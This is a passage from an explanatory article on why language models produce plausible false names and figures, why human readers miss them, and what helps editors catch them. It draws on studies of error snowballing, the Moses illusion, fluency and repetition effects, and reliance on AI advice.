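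To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues trained models on artificial sequences of tokens in which every "fact" was true by construction. The facts came in pairs that shared most of their wording, and one of each pair appeared more often. The relative hallucination rate R is the probability that the model gives the common answer to the rarer prompt, divided by the probability that it gives the common answer where that answer is correct. They found

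R = α log(P/P₀)

where P is how many times more often the common fact appears, and α and P₀ are constants. Each doubling of P therefore adds the same amount to R, whether from 2 to 4 or from 50 to 100.

R rose in the same way as the prompt grew longer relative to the part that distinguishes the rarer fact. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", that part is "singer", one of seven words, so the ratio is 7. GPT-4o shows this effect. When a short question put a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, the model correctly gave the cat no chance of being alive. When the dead cat was one item in a longer description, the model answered 50%. A long request for a travel article, full of general instructions about tone and audience, might similarly weaken the influence of the town's name.

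R also rose with model size, up to 13 billion parameters. Larger models don't necessarily make more errors overall, because they also learn more facts. Zhang and colleagues could not test the law on commercial models, whose training data is secret, so they offer only a few individual examples for those. They showed that much of the displaced knowledge could be recovered by comparing the model's predictions with and without a key word in the prompt, then boosting whatever the word contributes. On one set of questions about time, this method raised the accuracy of a small Llama 2 model from 41.4% to 65.0% without further training.

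*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found that, in its questions about pairs of scientists, models erred less often when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. For one Claude setting, the error rate was 17.4% in those cases, against 34.2% when the wrong candidate was not more famous. Specific associations, such as a scientist's link with an institution or an award, misled the models by overriding the deciding detail in the question. The most likely wrong river for Ostlebridge is therefore one that texts associate with market towns in that county, which may not be the most famous river in the country.

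### One error leads to another

Once the model has picked "Carrow", it generates the rest of the text partly from that word. The next paragraph may recommend a walk along the Carrow and describe a medieval bridge across it. This is called snowballing, after a 2024 study by Muru Zhang and colleagues. They found that models produced further claims to support early wrong answers, but labeled those claims as false when given them separately.

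*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) reports that snowballing is faster in larger models. The study covers 11 open models from the Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3 families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, all answering without a separate reasoning stage. The models wrote biographies, answers to open-ended factual questions, and descriptions of things that people had asked chatbots about. For the biographies and factual answers, a Claude model with web search split each response into atomic claims and checked them. For the descriptions, Claude checked the claims against a fixed set of web pages.

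The table gives the Qwen3 results for the open-ended questions. The end-of-response figures are calculated from the starting rate and the relative rise that Chakrabarti reports. The last three columns use only responses that mixed true and false claims, so that topics the model knew nothing about would not distort the comparison.

| Qwen3 model | False at start of response | False at end | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Ratio |
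|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63% | 72% | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| 1.7B | 38% | 57% | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| 4B | 27% | 49% | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| 8B | 21% | 42% | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |
| 14B | 19% | 34% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| 32B | 11% | 28% | not reported | not reported | not reported |

"Faster" here means a larger relative increase. The error rate of the largest model, 32B, rises by about 153% over a response, against 14% for the smallest. In percentage points, the rise is 9 for the smallest model, about 23 for the 4B model, where it peaks, and 17 for the largest. The gap between the "after a false claim" and "after a true claim" columns stays at about 20 points from 1.7B upwards, and the ratio between them grows because the larger models make fewer errors to begin with. The study's headline figure, a 39-fold increase in degradation, comes from the biographies, where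 the 1.7B model starts with a 90% error rate and can hardly get worse. The largest model is still the most accurate of the six at both the start and the end of a response.

The evidence that errors cluster is strong, since the ratio was above 1 at every size and at every sampling temperature tested, but the cause is less certain. Two neighbouring claims may both be false because they concern the same obscure event, not because one led to the other. To test this, Chakrabarti used a larger model to adjust the probabilities of the next tokens between pairs of false claims, which prevented 21 to 60% of the second errors. But the test included only pairs whose second claim was false, so any change in the wording might have removed some of these errors. A better-controlled test adjusted the probabilities at points throughout the response and reduced false claims by 35 to 74%. In four of the six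 models tested, the opposite adjustment gave little or no benefit.

Chakrabarti also found that the model's uncertainty about its next token jumps at the first false claim, then falls back by half within about one token. That would help explain why a sentence about walks along the Carrow is worded no more tentatively than one about the covered market.

In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) took 111 answers in which a model had stated a wrong fact and then built on it, replaced that fact, and had the model continue. With the correct fact in place, the share of answers containing a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Substituting a different wrong fact lowered the share about as much. When asked the question on its own, the models gave the right answer in only 2 of the 111 cases, so on little-known subjects they could not have recognised the falsehood they were building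 on. As Sadi and colleagues acknowledge, replacing the fact may break a chain of elaboration, or some of the later errors may have been independent of the first.

### Do the findings apply to frontier systems?

No one has shown that Chakrabarti's claim about size holds for today's leading commercial systems. The largest model in the study had 32 billion parameters, and none of the models used a reasoning stage or retrieval. Either could stop a false detail from growing. For example, a search for the Carrow might return a map that does not show Ostlebridge.

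The clustering probably carries over. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested included one with a reasoning stage and one with 120 billion parameters. Both made fewer later errors after the first error was replaced, although each contributed only about 20 answers. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) examined Google's and OpenAI's deep research systems, which search the web and write long reports. More than 57% of the errors that appeared to lead to later ones occurred early in the process. The links between errors are inferred from whether one claim follows from another, so they suggest a chain but don't prove it. The result also doesn't show whether errors snowball faster in larger models.

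### Where to look first

These findings suggest checking names, dates and figures attached to little-known subjects first, because there the model must supply something specific on weak evidence. Nobody has tested this order on editors, but *HalluSAE* (2026) offers some support, as it found separate internal features linked to swapped numbers and to swapped entities. A well-known name offers limited reassurance if the detail attached to it is obscure. Editors can also check whether a detail belongs to a similar, better-documented subject, such as the next town along the valley or an earlier model of the same kettle.

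When one claim proves false, the claims around it should be checked too. In the mixed responses from the 8B model, a claim that followed a false one was false half the time. A claim that followed a true one was still false 29% of the time, so the claims after an accurate opening also need checking. The editor should also trace the error back to where it first appears and forward to everything that depends on it. Changing "Carrow" to "Wenn" in the first sentence leaves the riverside walk and the medieval bridge unchecked, and replacing the name throughout could introduce a new error by putting a real bridge on the wrong river.

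Checking should also come before any rewriting by another model. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) followed false figures through a four-stage chain of models, in which raw numbers gradually became part of a narrative conclusion. GPT-4o's ability to detect the errors fell by 21.1 percentage points from the first stage to the last. A check at the first handover caught 75.4% of the errors, while they were still plain figures that could be compared with a reference. For example, a wrong visitor count for Ostlebridge is much easier to catch before a second model turns it into a sentence about the town's declining appeal.

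## Why a false name or figure reads as true

An editor who reads that Ostlebridge stands on the River Carrow will usually read on. Psychologists were studying such lapses about four decades before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, mostly by changing one word in a trivia question and counting how many people noticed. They found that people miss errors even in facts they know, and that a claim tends to seem truer when it is easy to read or when they have seen or heard it before. Other researchers have since asked people to judge AI-written text. But the experiments on how people miss errors and judge truth mostly used single questions or statements, so applying their findings to a travel article or a catalogue takes some inference.

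### The Moses illusion

In 1981 the psychologists Erickson and Mattson asked people, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most answered "two", although in the Bible the Ark was Noah's. The participants had fair warning, because the instructions explained that some questions might be distorted and have no answer. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, report that across four such questions, people who knew the relevant facts still gave the wrong answer 52.3% of the time. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, or a semantic illusion. (Kim and colleagues also use "semantic illusion" for a type of model error, a confident mistake that disappears when someone rewords the question.)

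Erickson and Mattson then moved the name to the front and asked people to judge whether statements such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark" were true or false. The error rate dropped to 26.5%. The drop may not mean that a false name is easier to spot at the start of a sentence, because the two versions also differed in other ways. Büttner points out in the doctoral thesis *Moses and the Ark* (2002) that the first version showed each question on a screen for five seconds, while the second used a printed booklet that people read at their own pace.

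The change from questions to statements probably mattered as well. Büttner gave eight facts to 40 students, presenting each fact as a question to half of them and as a statement to the rest. The students were fooled by 47.5% of the questions and 31.3% of the statements, perhaps because thinking of an answer takes attention away from the wording. In a Dutch experiment from 1997 that Büttner reviews, moving a wrong name from the start of a statement to the end made almost no difference (25.3% against 24.2%).

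Emphasis seems to matter more than position. When French-speaking participants read sentences of the form "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark", they missed the error 9.2% of the time, against 34.1% when the sentence stressed something else. Readers also miss more errors in subordinate clauses. In a 1987 study by Baker and Wagner, people asked to underline false information in short paragraphs caught 80% of the errors in main clauses but 69% of those in subordinate ones. The Ostlebridge sentence mentions its river in an aside, "a market town on the River Carrow", while the main clause is about visitors and the covered market.

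The leading explanation for the illusion is partial matching, in which readers check whether the sentence as a whole is close enough to what they remember instead of comparing every word. Moses is close to Noah because both are Old Testament figures who received commands from God that involved water. When Erickson and Mattson used "Nixon" instead of "Moses", the illusion disappeared. In another Dutch experiment, people missed 29% of wrong names closely related to the right one and 16% of those less closely related.

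Evidence from two studies counts against the simpler explanation that people notice the mistake and politely answer the question the experimenter must have meant. Reder and Kusbit found in 1991 that people were faster and more accurate when told to ignore such errors than when told to report them. If people noticed the errors and chose to overlook them, ignoring them should have been the harder task. Speckmann and Unkelbach always offered the answer "This question can't be answered in this form", yet participants in one experiment still fell for 52.6% of the distorted questions. Counting only facts that participants later showed they knew barely changed the result.

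People might also miss false details because they aren't trying to catch them. To test this, Speckmann and Unkelbach paid some students 30 cents for each right answer and took away 30 cents for each wrong one, with no penalty for "don't know". A student could earn up to €12 on top of a flat €4. In the first of two experiments, the average number of errors on 20 distorted questions fell from 9.6 without incentives to 8.1 with the highest incentives. In the second, it fell from 8.2 to 7.5, which could be due to chance. With the two experiments combined, the drop in errors was statistically reliable, but the number of correct answers did not increase, and students mainly said "don't know" more often.

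Telling an editor that accuracy matters is therefore unlikely to be enough, at least if the editor relies on memory. These participants also knew the facts, which most readers of a travel article don't. Even a resident of Ostlebridge might overlook the Carrow, and a reader who has never been there has nothing to compare it with.

### Ease of reading

Processing fluency is how easy a statement feels to read and take in. In 1999 Reber and Schwarz tested whether it affects belief, using statements such as "Osorno is a city in Chile". Some appeared in colours that stood out from the background and others in colours that were hard to read. According to the summary in *Processing of veracity cues* (Antes, Schwan and Huff, 2025), participants judged the hard-to-read statements true at about chance level and the easy ones true more often than chance, whether or not they were true.

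Readers may have learned to treat ease of reading as a sign of truth, because familiar claims are usually easier to take in and are often right. Antes and colleagues describe an experiment by Unkelbach that supports this. In a training phase, the hard-to-read statements tended to be the true ones, and afterwards participants were more likely to judge hard-to-read statements true than easy ones.

The colour effect is not very dependable, however. Schmidt and Heck (2026) note in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* that tests of visual contrast have given mixed results. Fluency can also come from wording. In an experiment from 2000, people were more likely to accept the saying "woes unite foes" than a non-rhyming version with the same meaning.

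Fluency may also affect whether readers catch an error. In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, Song and Schwarz (2008) asked 32 students how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark (it was Noah), with the question printed in either plain black Arial or a grey script font. With the plain font, 88% missed the error and answered "two", compared with 53% with the script font. In a second experiment, they asked 60 students what swallowed Joshua (it was Jonah), and 47% missed the error with the plain font, compared with 23% with the script font.

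Proofreading in a hard-to-read font might make editors doubt correct facts as well as false ones. Song and Schwarz also asked an undistorted question, about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. In the first experiment, correct answers to it fell from 88% to 53% with the script font. The difficult print seems to have made students doubt whatever answer came to mind first, including the right one. Each experiment also used only one distorted question, and Antes and colleagues report that later research has questioned how robust the benefits of hard-to-read text are.

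These experiments varied fonts, colours and rhymes, but none varied the quality of the prose. A smooth, well-organised paragraph is presumably easier to take in than a clumsy one, so it is reasonable to suspect, by extrapolation, that a model's polished style makes the Carrow more believable.

Some psychologists have found that a photograph can raise belief in a claim even when it gives no evidence for it, perhaps because it makes the claim easier to imagine. But in the first experiment of *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, uninformative pictures had no effect on judgements of truth, which depended entirely on whether the statement came from an expert, a layperson or an unknown source. It is therefore uncertain how much a generated image of a riverside market would add to a travel article's credibility. The image would not be evidence for the article's claims,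 because an image generator can draw a realistic river whether or not the article names it correctly.

### Repetition

People are more likely to believe a statement that they have seen before. Psychologists have known about this since 1977 and call it the truth effect, or the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, people read some statements, do something else for a while, and then rate how true each statement in a longer list seems. Half of the statements in that list are new. Different participants see different halves in advance, so the repeated statements are not more plausible to begin with. Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, put the usual effect at about half a standard deviation, and a single earlier exposure is enough to produce it.

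In 2015, Fazio and colleagues tested whether knowledge protects people from believing repeated falsehoods, for example whether a reader who knows that Paris is the capital of France will still reject "Lyon is the capital of France" after seeing it many times. They used true and false statements, some about facts that participants probably knew and some about facts they probably didn't. They then compared two models of how people decide whether a statement is true, both of which use three probabilities. K is the chance that a reader retrieves the relevant fact, F is the chance that the reader relies on how easy or familiar the statement feels and so answers "true", and G is the chance that the reader guesses "true" when neither of these happens.

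If readers search their knowledge first, the probability that they accept a false statement is

(1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

If they go by familiarity first, and consult their knowledge only when familiarity does not settle the matter, it is

F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Repetition raises the chance (F) that a statement's familiarity leads a reader to accept it. As an invented example, suppose repetition raises F from 0.2 to 0.4. The reader has a 0.6 chance of retrieving the relevant fact (K) and a 0.5 chance of guessing "true" when neither knowledge nor familiarity decides the answer (G). In the knowledge-first model, where familiarity matters only if retrieval fails, acceptance of a false statement rises from 24% to 28%. In the familiarity-first model, where knowledge matters only if familiarity doesn't decide the answer, it rises from 36% to 52%. The models differ most for a reader who always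 retrieves the fact. That reader never accepts the falsehood in the knowledge-first model, but accepts it with probability F in the familiarity-first model.

Fazio and colleagues found that the familiarity-first model fitted their data well and the knowledge-first model fitted badly, and they concluded that knowledge does not protect against the effect. In January 2026, Schmidt and Heck revisited this with three experiments that also varied the share of true statements on the list. Repetition made people worse at telling true statements from false ones, as the familiarity-first model predicts. However, the original comparison had assumed that people's knowledge is the same for true and false statements, and without that assumption Schmidt and Heck could not reject the knowledge-first model. They also caution that F may reflect recognition or coherence as well as ease of reading. It is therefore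 still unsettled whether familiarity overrides what people know or only affects their judgment when they lack knowledge.

This dispute hardly matters for most claims about small towns and kettles. When no reader knows the fact, K is zero and both formulas reduce to F + (1 − F) × G. With the same invented figures, repetition raises acceptance from 60% to 70% in both models.

Repetition can also make claims seem truer to people who have reason to resist them. Jiang and colleagues showed climate-sceptic claims to people who accepted climate science. Fifteen minutes later, participants rated those claims about half a point truer than new claims of the same kind on a six-point scale. They still gave higher ratings to claims that matched their own views.

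Jiang and colleagues and *The evasive truth* (Sasaki, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023) both cite several experiments that found the effect for claims about products. A shopper who has already read on two websites that the Tolwick K20 has a five-year guarantee may well believe it more readily on a third, even if all three sites copied the claim from the same generated description.

It is less clear whether a familiar name, such as a well-known brand, is enough by itself to make an invented specification more believable. In an older experiment, people who had read only the phrase "a hen's body temperature" were later more likely to believe a specific figure for it. Sasaki and colleagues flashed topic words on a screen, ten times each for 30 milliseconds, and found no increase in belief when participants later read statements about those topics. Most participants in the group meant to see the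 words did see them. However, the exposures were very brief, and the 72 participants read the statements in Japanese, while most earlier studies took place at Western universities.

A false detail can also recur within an article, because a model tends to build on its own errors. Sasaki and colleagues cite evidence that seeing a statement makes paraphrases of it seem truer, so by the third mention of the Carrow, readers may feel they already knew of the river. This is also an inference, because the experiments used separate statements rather than continuous articles.

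### Why places and brands slip past

False place and brand names may be especially easy to miss because names carry little meaning that could clash with the rest of the sentence. A kettle that holds 1.7 kilometres is obviously wrong, but nothing about the word "Carrow" reveals which towns the river passes. This explanation is plausible but untested. The nearest test is a pilot study by Büttner, in which 15 people judged statements containing a wrong name, noun, verb or adjective. They missed 7.4% of the wrong names, 4.1% of the nouns, 7.8% of the verbs and 5.9% of the adjectives, and the differences were not statistically significant. With so few people and errors, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Its names were also famous, such as Batman in place of Superman, and mean far more to most readers than an unfamiliar river or model number does.

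The false item is usually also of the right kind, which makes it harder to notice. The evidence for this is better. People miss the error more often when Moses replaces Noah in a question about the ark than when Nixon does, and they miss closely related names more often than distant ones. The situation described also matters. In 1993 Barton and Sanford asked people where to bury the survivors of an accident. For a plane crash, 26 to 46% noticed that survivors should not be buried, depending on the wording, compared with 73 to 93% for a bicycle crash. Burials fit the idea of a plane crash so well that many people apparently did not take in the word "survivors".

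Model errors often fit in this way, like the wrong makers in Lu and colleagues' tests or the river from the next valley. The experiments on readers didn't test rivers or guarantees, but Reder and Kusbit included altered dates among their questions, so the illusion is not limited to people's names.

True details can make a false one nearby more acceptable. Büttner tested a version of this online with 138 people, who all judged the same 12 distorted statements mixed with 38 others. They missed 26.6% of the errors when most of the other statements were true, compared with 18.3% when most were false. Those who saw mostly true statements were also better at accepting true ones and worse at rejecting ordinary false ones, which suggests that they had become biased toward answering "true". A travel article with nearly every detail right could have the same effect, though Büttner used a list of unrelated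 statements.

The evidence on details within a single sentence is less consistent. Reder and Cleeremans told people to look out for errors in the questions they were asked. People responded correctly to 63% of distorted questions with few words associated with the expected answer, but to only 34% of those with many. Büttner later varied the length of true-or-false statements and found no significant effect. It is therefore uncertain whether the real market, opening date and trading days make the Carrow harder to catch than it would be in a shorter sentence.

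A false name or figure probably reads as true mainly because few readers know the correct one. Speckmann and Unkelbach asked about well-known stories and people, yet their online participants knew the key name only 73% of the time. The figure must be far lower for the length of a particular kettle's guarantee, although nobody has measured it. Readers who don't know the fact have to judge the claim by how plausible it seems, and a model's errors usually seem plausible.

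Some psychologists think that people accept a statement in the act of understanding it and reject it only afterwards, if they have attention to spare. Gilbert and colleagues argued for this view in the early 1990s, using experiments in which people saw statements marked as true or false, in some cases by colour. Distracted participants were more likely to remember false statements as true than true ones as false. Antes and colleagues describe several challenges to this view. In one experiment, the lean towards "true" appeared only when participants could not answer "unsure". Somebody reading a travel article is not asked to judge whether it is true, so it is hard to know which result applies better to such readers.

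Readers may also see little reason to check, because most of them lose nothing by being wrong about a river. This step has been tested the least. The experiments with money suggest that higher stakes do little to help people notice errors, but those students had to answer from memory, with their phones switched off. Outside the laboratory, higher stakes can lead a reader to check another source. Someone about to drive to Ostlebridge for a riverside walk may open a map, and a shopper choosing between two kettles may look up the guarantee on the maker's website, but someone reading either text to pass the time probably will not check.

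## How people judge AI-written answers, and what helps them catch errors

Most experiments on the Moses illusion predate chatbots, so they don't show how people treat an answer from a machine. Since 2024, several teams have tested this by showing people AI-written answers, some true and some false, and recording what participants believe or do. Some also tested aids such as warnings, links and search results. A useful aid lowers belief in false answers without lowering belief in true ones.

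### Telling true answers from false ones

For *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), Nahar, Seo and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer 54 general questions in three ways: truthfully, with a subtle fabrication, and with a blatant one. One question was what colour the sun is when viewed from space. The genuine answer was white, the "minor hallucination" was pale violet, and the "major hallucination" was neon green, which space agencies supposedly keep secret. Each of 419 people rated the accuracy of 18 answers from 1 to 5. *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 560 people and three newer models.

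In the later experiment, people without any aid rated genuine answers 3.98 on average, minor hallucinations 3.66 and major ones 3.01. This order is correct, but minor hallucinations scored only about a third of a point below genuine answers, and people were least confident when rating them. An error like the wrong river at Ostlebridge is probably harder to spot than one like a violet sun. People who enjoy analytical thinking were better at spotting major hallucinations, but no better at spotting minor ones.

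Readers also can't see how sure the model was. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured this for multiple-choice questions as the probability the model gave to its chosen option. For short trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". They then showed 301 people the models' explanations without these probabilities and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right.

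The calibration gap is the difference between the readers' confidence and the model's. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well readers and the model separate right answers from wrong ones. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations increased their confidence further but not the answers' accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions across a wide range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50 to 63% of the time. The overestimate may be smaller where models are right more often.

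### Answers that replace "I don't know"

A wrong AI answer can also make people less willing to say they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Stronger models often answered most of the questions correctly, so the experiments show how people respond to bad advice but don't measure how often chatbots give it.

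The five experiments involved 3,132 people, who could always decline to answer. In the first, people without AI declined 36% of the time, while those who could ask the model declined 6% of the time. In a replication, the rates were 44% and 3%. Three further experiments also tested the effect of payment. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the results of the second of these three experiments, which had 843 people. The "wrong" column is calculated from the other two.

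| Group | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| AI available, no payment | 11% | 87% | 2% |
| No AI, payment | 27% | 32% | 41% |
| AI available, payment | 16% | 76% | 8% |

Right answers fell from 28% to 11% when unpaid participants could ask the model, so some of them must have followed its advice on questions they would otherwise have got right. On these figures, paid participants lost about half a cent per question without AI and about 6 cents with it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, access to AI raised it from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 among unpaid participants.

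The last experiment displayed the advice automatically, as a search engine does with its generated summary. Without payment, participants declined to answer 35% of the time when there was no AI and 1% of the time when the advice appeared. An editor is in a similar position, because the article names a river before the editor has thought about which one it might be. This comparison is an inference, because the participants were answering questions, not reviewing a text.

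Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this kind of uncritical adoption "cognitive surrender". They gave people reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and secretly controlled whether a chatbot gave the right answer or the tempting one. In their first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot got 45.8% right. Those with access got 71.0% right when the chatbot was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. People with access consulted it on about half of the puzzles and adopted the wrong answers it gave them about 80% of the time, although they could have checked those answers by working through the puzzles.

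### Explanations that persuade

Chatbots usually support their answers with details, which can make a wrong answer more convincing. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked each of 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers. A fictional chatbot answered every question and was right half the time. Its responses included an explanation, three links, both or neither.

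Without links, adding an explanation raised agreement with Theta's right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%. It also raised agreement with its wrong answers, from 78.2% to 82.8%. (The bare wrong answers were more popular than the bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

Some explanations contradicted the answer they accompanied. One response claimed that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but its own figures, about 213 million people in Brazil and 430 million on the continent, put the share at roughly half. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those that had consistent ones. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations had this flaw, and the researchers did not assign it at random, so other features of those questions may explain some of the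 difference.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared types of explanation. The participants were high-school graduates who knew the basics of maths, physics and chemistry but mostly could not solve the difficult exam problems they were given. Each group of 25 saw a different type of explanation and judged eight answers, half of them wrong.

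| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, showing people the full reasoning raised their acceptance of right answers only, although the paper concludes that reasoning traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Both the summary and the arguments for and against improved judgement of right and wrong answers. The arguments helped more, but the paper wrongly describes them as the only format that improved both. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so the seven-point drop in accepted errors could easily be due to chance. Asking for both sides is promising,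 but this experiment is too small to establish that it works.

### What each aid did

Another way to help readers is to mark uncertainty. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested three ways of doing this in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the argument, and a third saw uncertain words shaded red. A control group saw none of these. Everyone could open links or search the web before deciding.

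The next table compares the aids, giving each figure first without the aid and then with it. The ratings come from the two experiments on hallucinated answers, and the figures for links come from the Theta experiment. The last row comes from Shaw and Nave's third experiment and covers only the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot.

| Aid | Measure | False answers | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
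| General warning | Rating, 1 to 5 | Minor 3.29 → 3.13; major 2.56 → 2.30 | 3.98 → 4.00 |
| Search results shown with the answer | Rating, 1 to 5 | Minor 3.66 → 3.37; major 3.01 → 2.65 | 3.98 → 3.99 |
| Search run by the reader | Rating, 1 to 5 | Minor 3.66 → 3.42; major 3.01 → 2.63 | 3.98 → 4.16 |
| Links, no explanation | Agreement | 78.2% → 68.2% | 67.2% → 73.4% |
| Links and an explanation, against an explanation alone | Agreement | 82.8% → 76.9% | 78.2% → 79.9% |
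| One uncertainty score | Agreement | 51.7% → 55.1% | 82.7% → 76.6% |
| Uncertainty for each step | Agreement | 51.7% → 51.9% | 82.7% → 82.0% |
| Uncertainty for each word | Agreement | 51.7% → 57.3% | 82.7% → 88.6% |
| Payment with feedback | Following the advice | 80.0% → 57.7% | 87.6% → 92.2% |

A warning that answers might contain inaccurate information lowered belief in false answers without lowering belief in true ones. The effect was small, at 0.16 points for minor hallucinations. The warning appeared with every answer, so its effect might wear off in daily use. More specific warnings have had mixed results. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a Boston University experiment in which students were warned about ChatGPT's weaknesses in summarising academic sources and in complex maths. The warned students checked the summaries more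 often, but not the maths. Some said they already trusted AI with maths, and some blamed the time limit.

Search results lowered ratings of both kinds of hallucination, whether researchers supplied the results or readers searched for themselves. Genuine answers scored 0.32 points above minor hallucinations with no search, 0.62 with supplied results and 0.74 when readers ran their own searches. Only readers' own searches raised belief in genuine answers, even though the two sets of results were equally relevant and accurate.

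About 91% of the searches returned at least one correct answer, a rate that is unlikely for searches about a small town's river or an obscure kettle. Nahar, Lee and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Aslett and colleagues, in which searching for information about false news could make people more likely to believe it. The quality of the search results therefore matters as much as the decision to search.

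**Links.** When Theta gave no explanation, links reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points. The rise in agreement with right answers was not statistically significant. All the links were real and relevant, and most of the pages seemed accurate, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Links also made people more confident in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong. For wrong answers without an explanation, confidence rose from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. Invented or irrelevant references might add the same credibility to an article without giving readers any way to catch its errors.

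Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that people answered most accurately with links alone when the chatbot was wrong, and with links and an explanation when it was right. If people responded the same way however often the chatbot was right, adding explanations to links would produce more correct final answers for any chatbot that is right more than about 57% of the time. This is a reason to include explanations, but an editor looking for the remaining errors still has to allow for explanations making wrong answers more convincing.

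None of the three formats for marking uncertainty made people's final answers more accurate. Shading individual words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, with no sign that the effect depended on whether the AI was right. Scores for each step made people less sure of their own answers but also less likely to check them. People who saw these scores opened links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the control group. One participant saw no need to check because the tool seemed to have summarised all the key information.

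Steyvers and colleagues had better results with words. They had the models begin their explanations with language expressing low, medium or high confidence. When this language matched the model's measured confidence, the calibration and discrimination gaps both narrowed. The results may differ because Villavicencio and colleagues relied partly on the model's self-reported confidence scores, which are often too high. They also measured people's final answers after a chance to search, whereas Steyvers and colleagues measured belief in the model's answer. Both kinds of marking depend on how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy, and a model can be as confident in some falsehoods as it is in facts.

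**Payment.** Payment alone made Marcoccia and colleagues' participants ask for advice less often, on an average of 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27 in the experiment tabulated earlier. They also got more answers right, but still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. Because the advice was nearly always wrong, these experiments can't show whether payment also makes people reject good advice.

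Bonuses and feedback together can help people catch a chatbot's errors, at least for puzzles. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, which had 450 participants, one group received neither. The other received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This second group rejected wrong advice about twice as often and followed right advice slightly more. The design doesn't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Feedback may explain much of the difference, since it showed people that the chatbot could be wrong.

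### A reviewing routine

For the Ostlebridge article, these results suggest that looking outside the text is better than reading it more carefully. An editor could treat every name, date and figure as unverified until they find outside evidence for it. Nobody has tested this rule. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants could always decline to answer but rarely did so once advice was available, so merely offering an "unverified" label is unlikely to be enough. Making it the default would require the editor to find evidence before accepting the Carrow.

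The editor should then run a search instead of relying on what the model supplies. It makes sense to search for the question ("Which river runs through Ostlebridge?") rather than the article's answer, because a search that includes "Carrow" will favour pages that mention Carrow. The results supplied in Nahar, Lee and colleagues' experiment also came from searching for the question.

If the article has links, the editor should open them and find the sentence that supports the claim. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. A quick look at a relevant page is still weak protection, because nearly two thirds of the answers from people who clicked were wrong, and those people may have been more careful to begin with.

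A fluent explanation of why a claim is true can reveal an error, though it should not count as evidence for the claim. The editor can compare the figures with each other, as with the Brazilian population, or notice that the Tolwick text gives a five-year guarantee in one paragraph and 24 months of cover in another. Asking a model for arguments against a claim may turn up something else to check. So may a tool that marks uncertain words, as long as the editor doesn't treat unmarked words as safe.

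Reviewers also need time. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, when the chatbot was wrong, a 30-second limit per puzzle cut accuracy among its regular users from 20.4% to 12.1%. A publisher could also tell reviewers which errors they missed, perhaps by planting a few known ones in practice texts. The results on feedback suggest that this would help, but they come from puzzles rather than text review.

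Nearly all of this evidence comes from members of the public judging short answers to quiz questions, exam problems or puzzles. None of the experiments tested whether professional editors could find a single factual error, such as the wrong river, in an otherwise accurate article. In several, people were instructed to judge accuracy, which may have made them more alert than someone editing for style. The hallucinations in the two rating experiments were also created deliberately, and errors that models make unprompted may be harder to spot.

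The AI was also wrong at least a third of the time in all these experiments, and almost always on the film questions. Errors are rarer in most published prose, which may make them easier to miss. Büttner's readers overlooked more errors when most of the other statements were true. Sophie Nightingale, a psychologist at Lancaster University, told Scientific American that people who never discover an AI tool's errors have no reason to question it.

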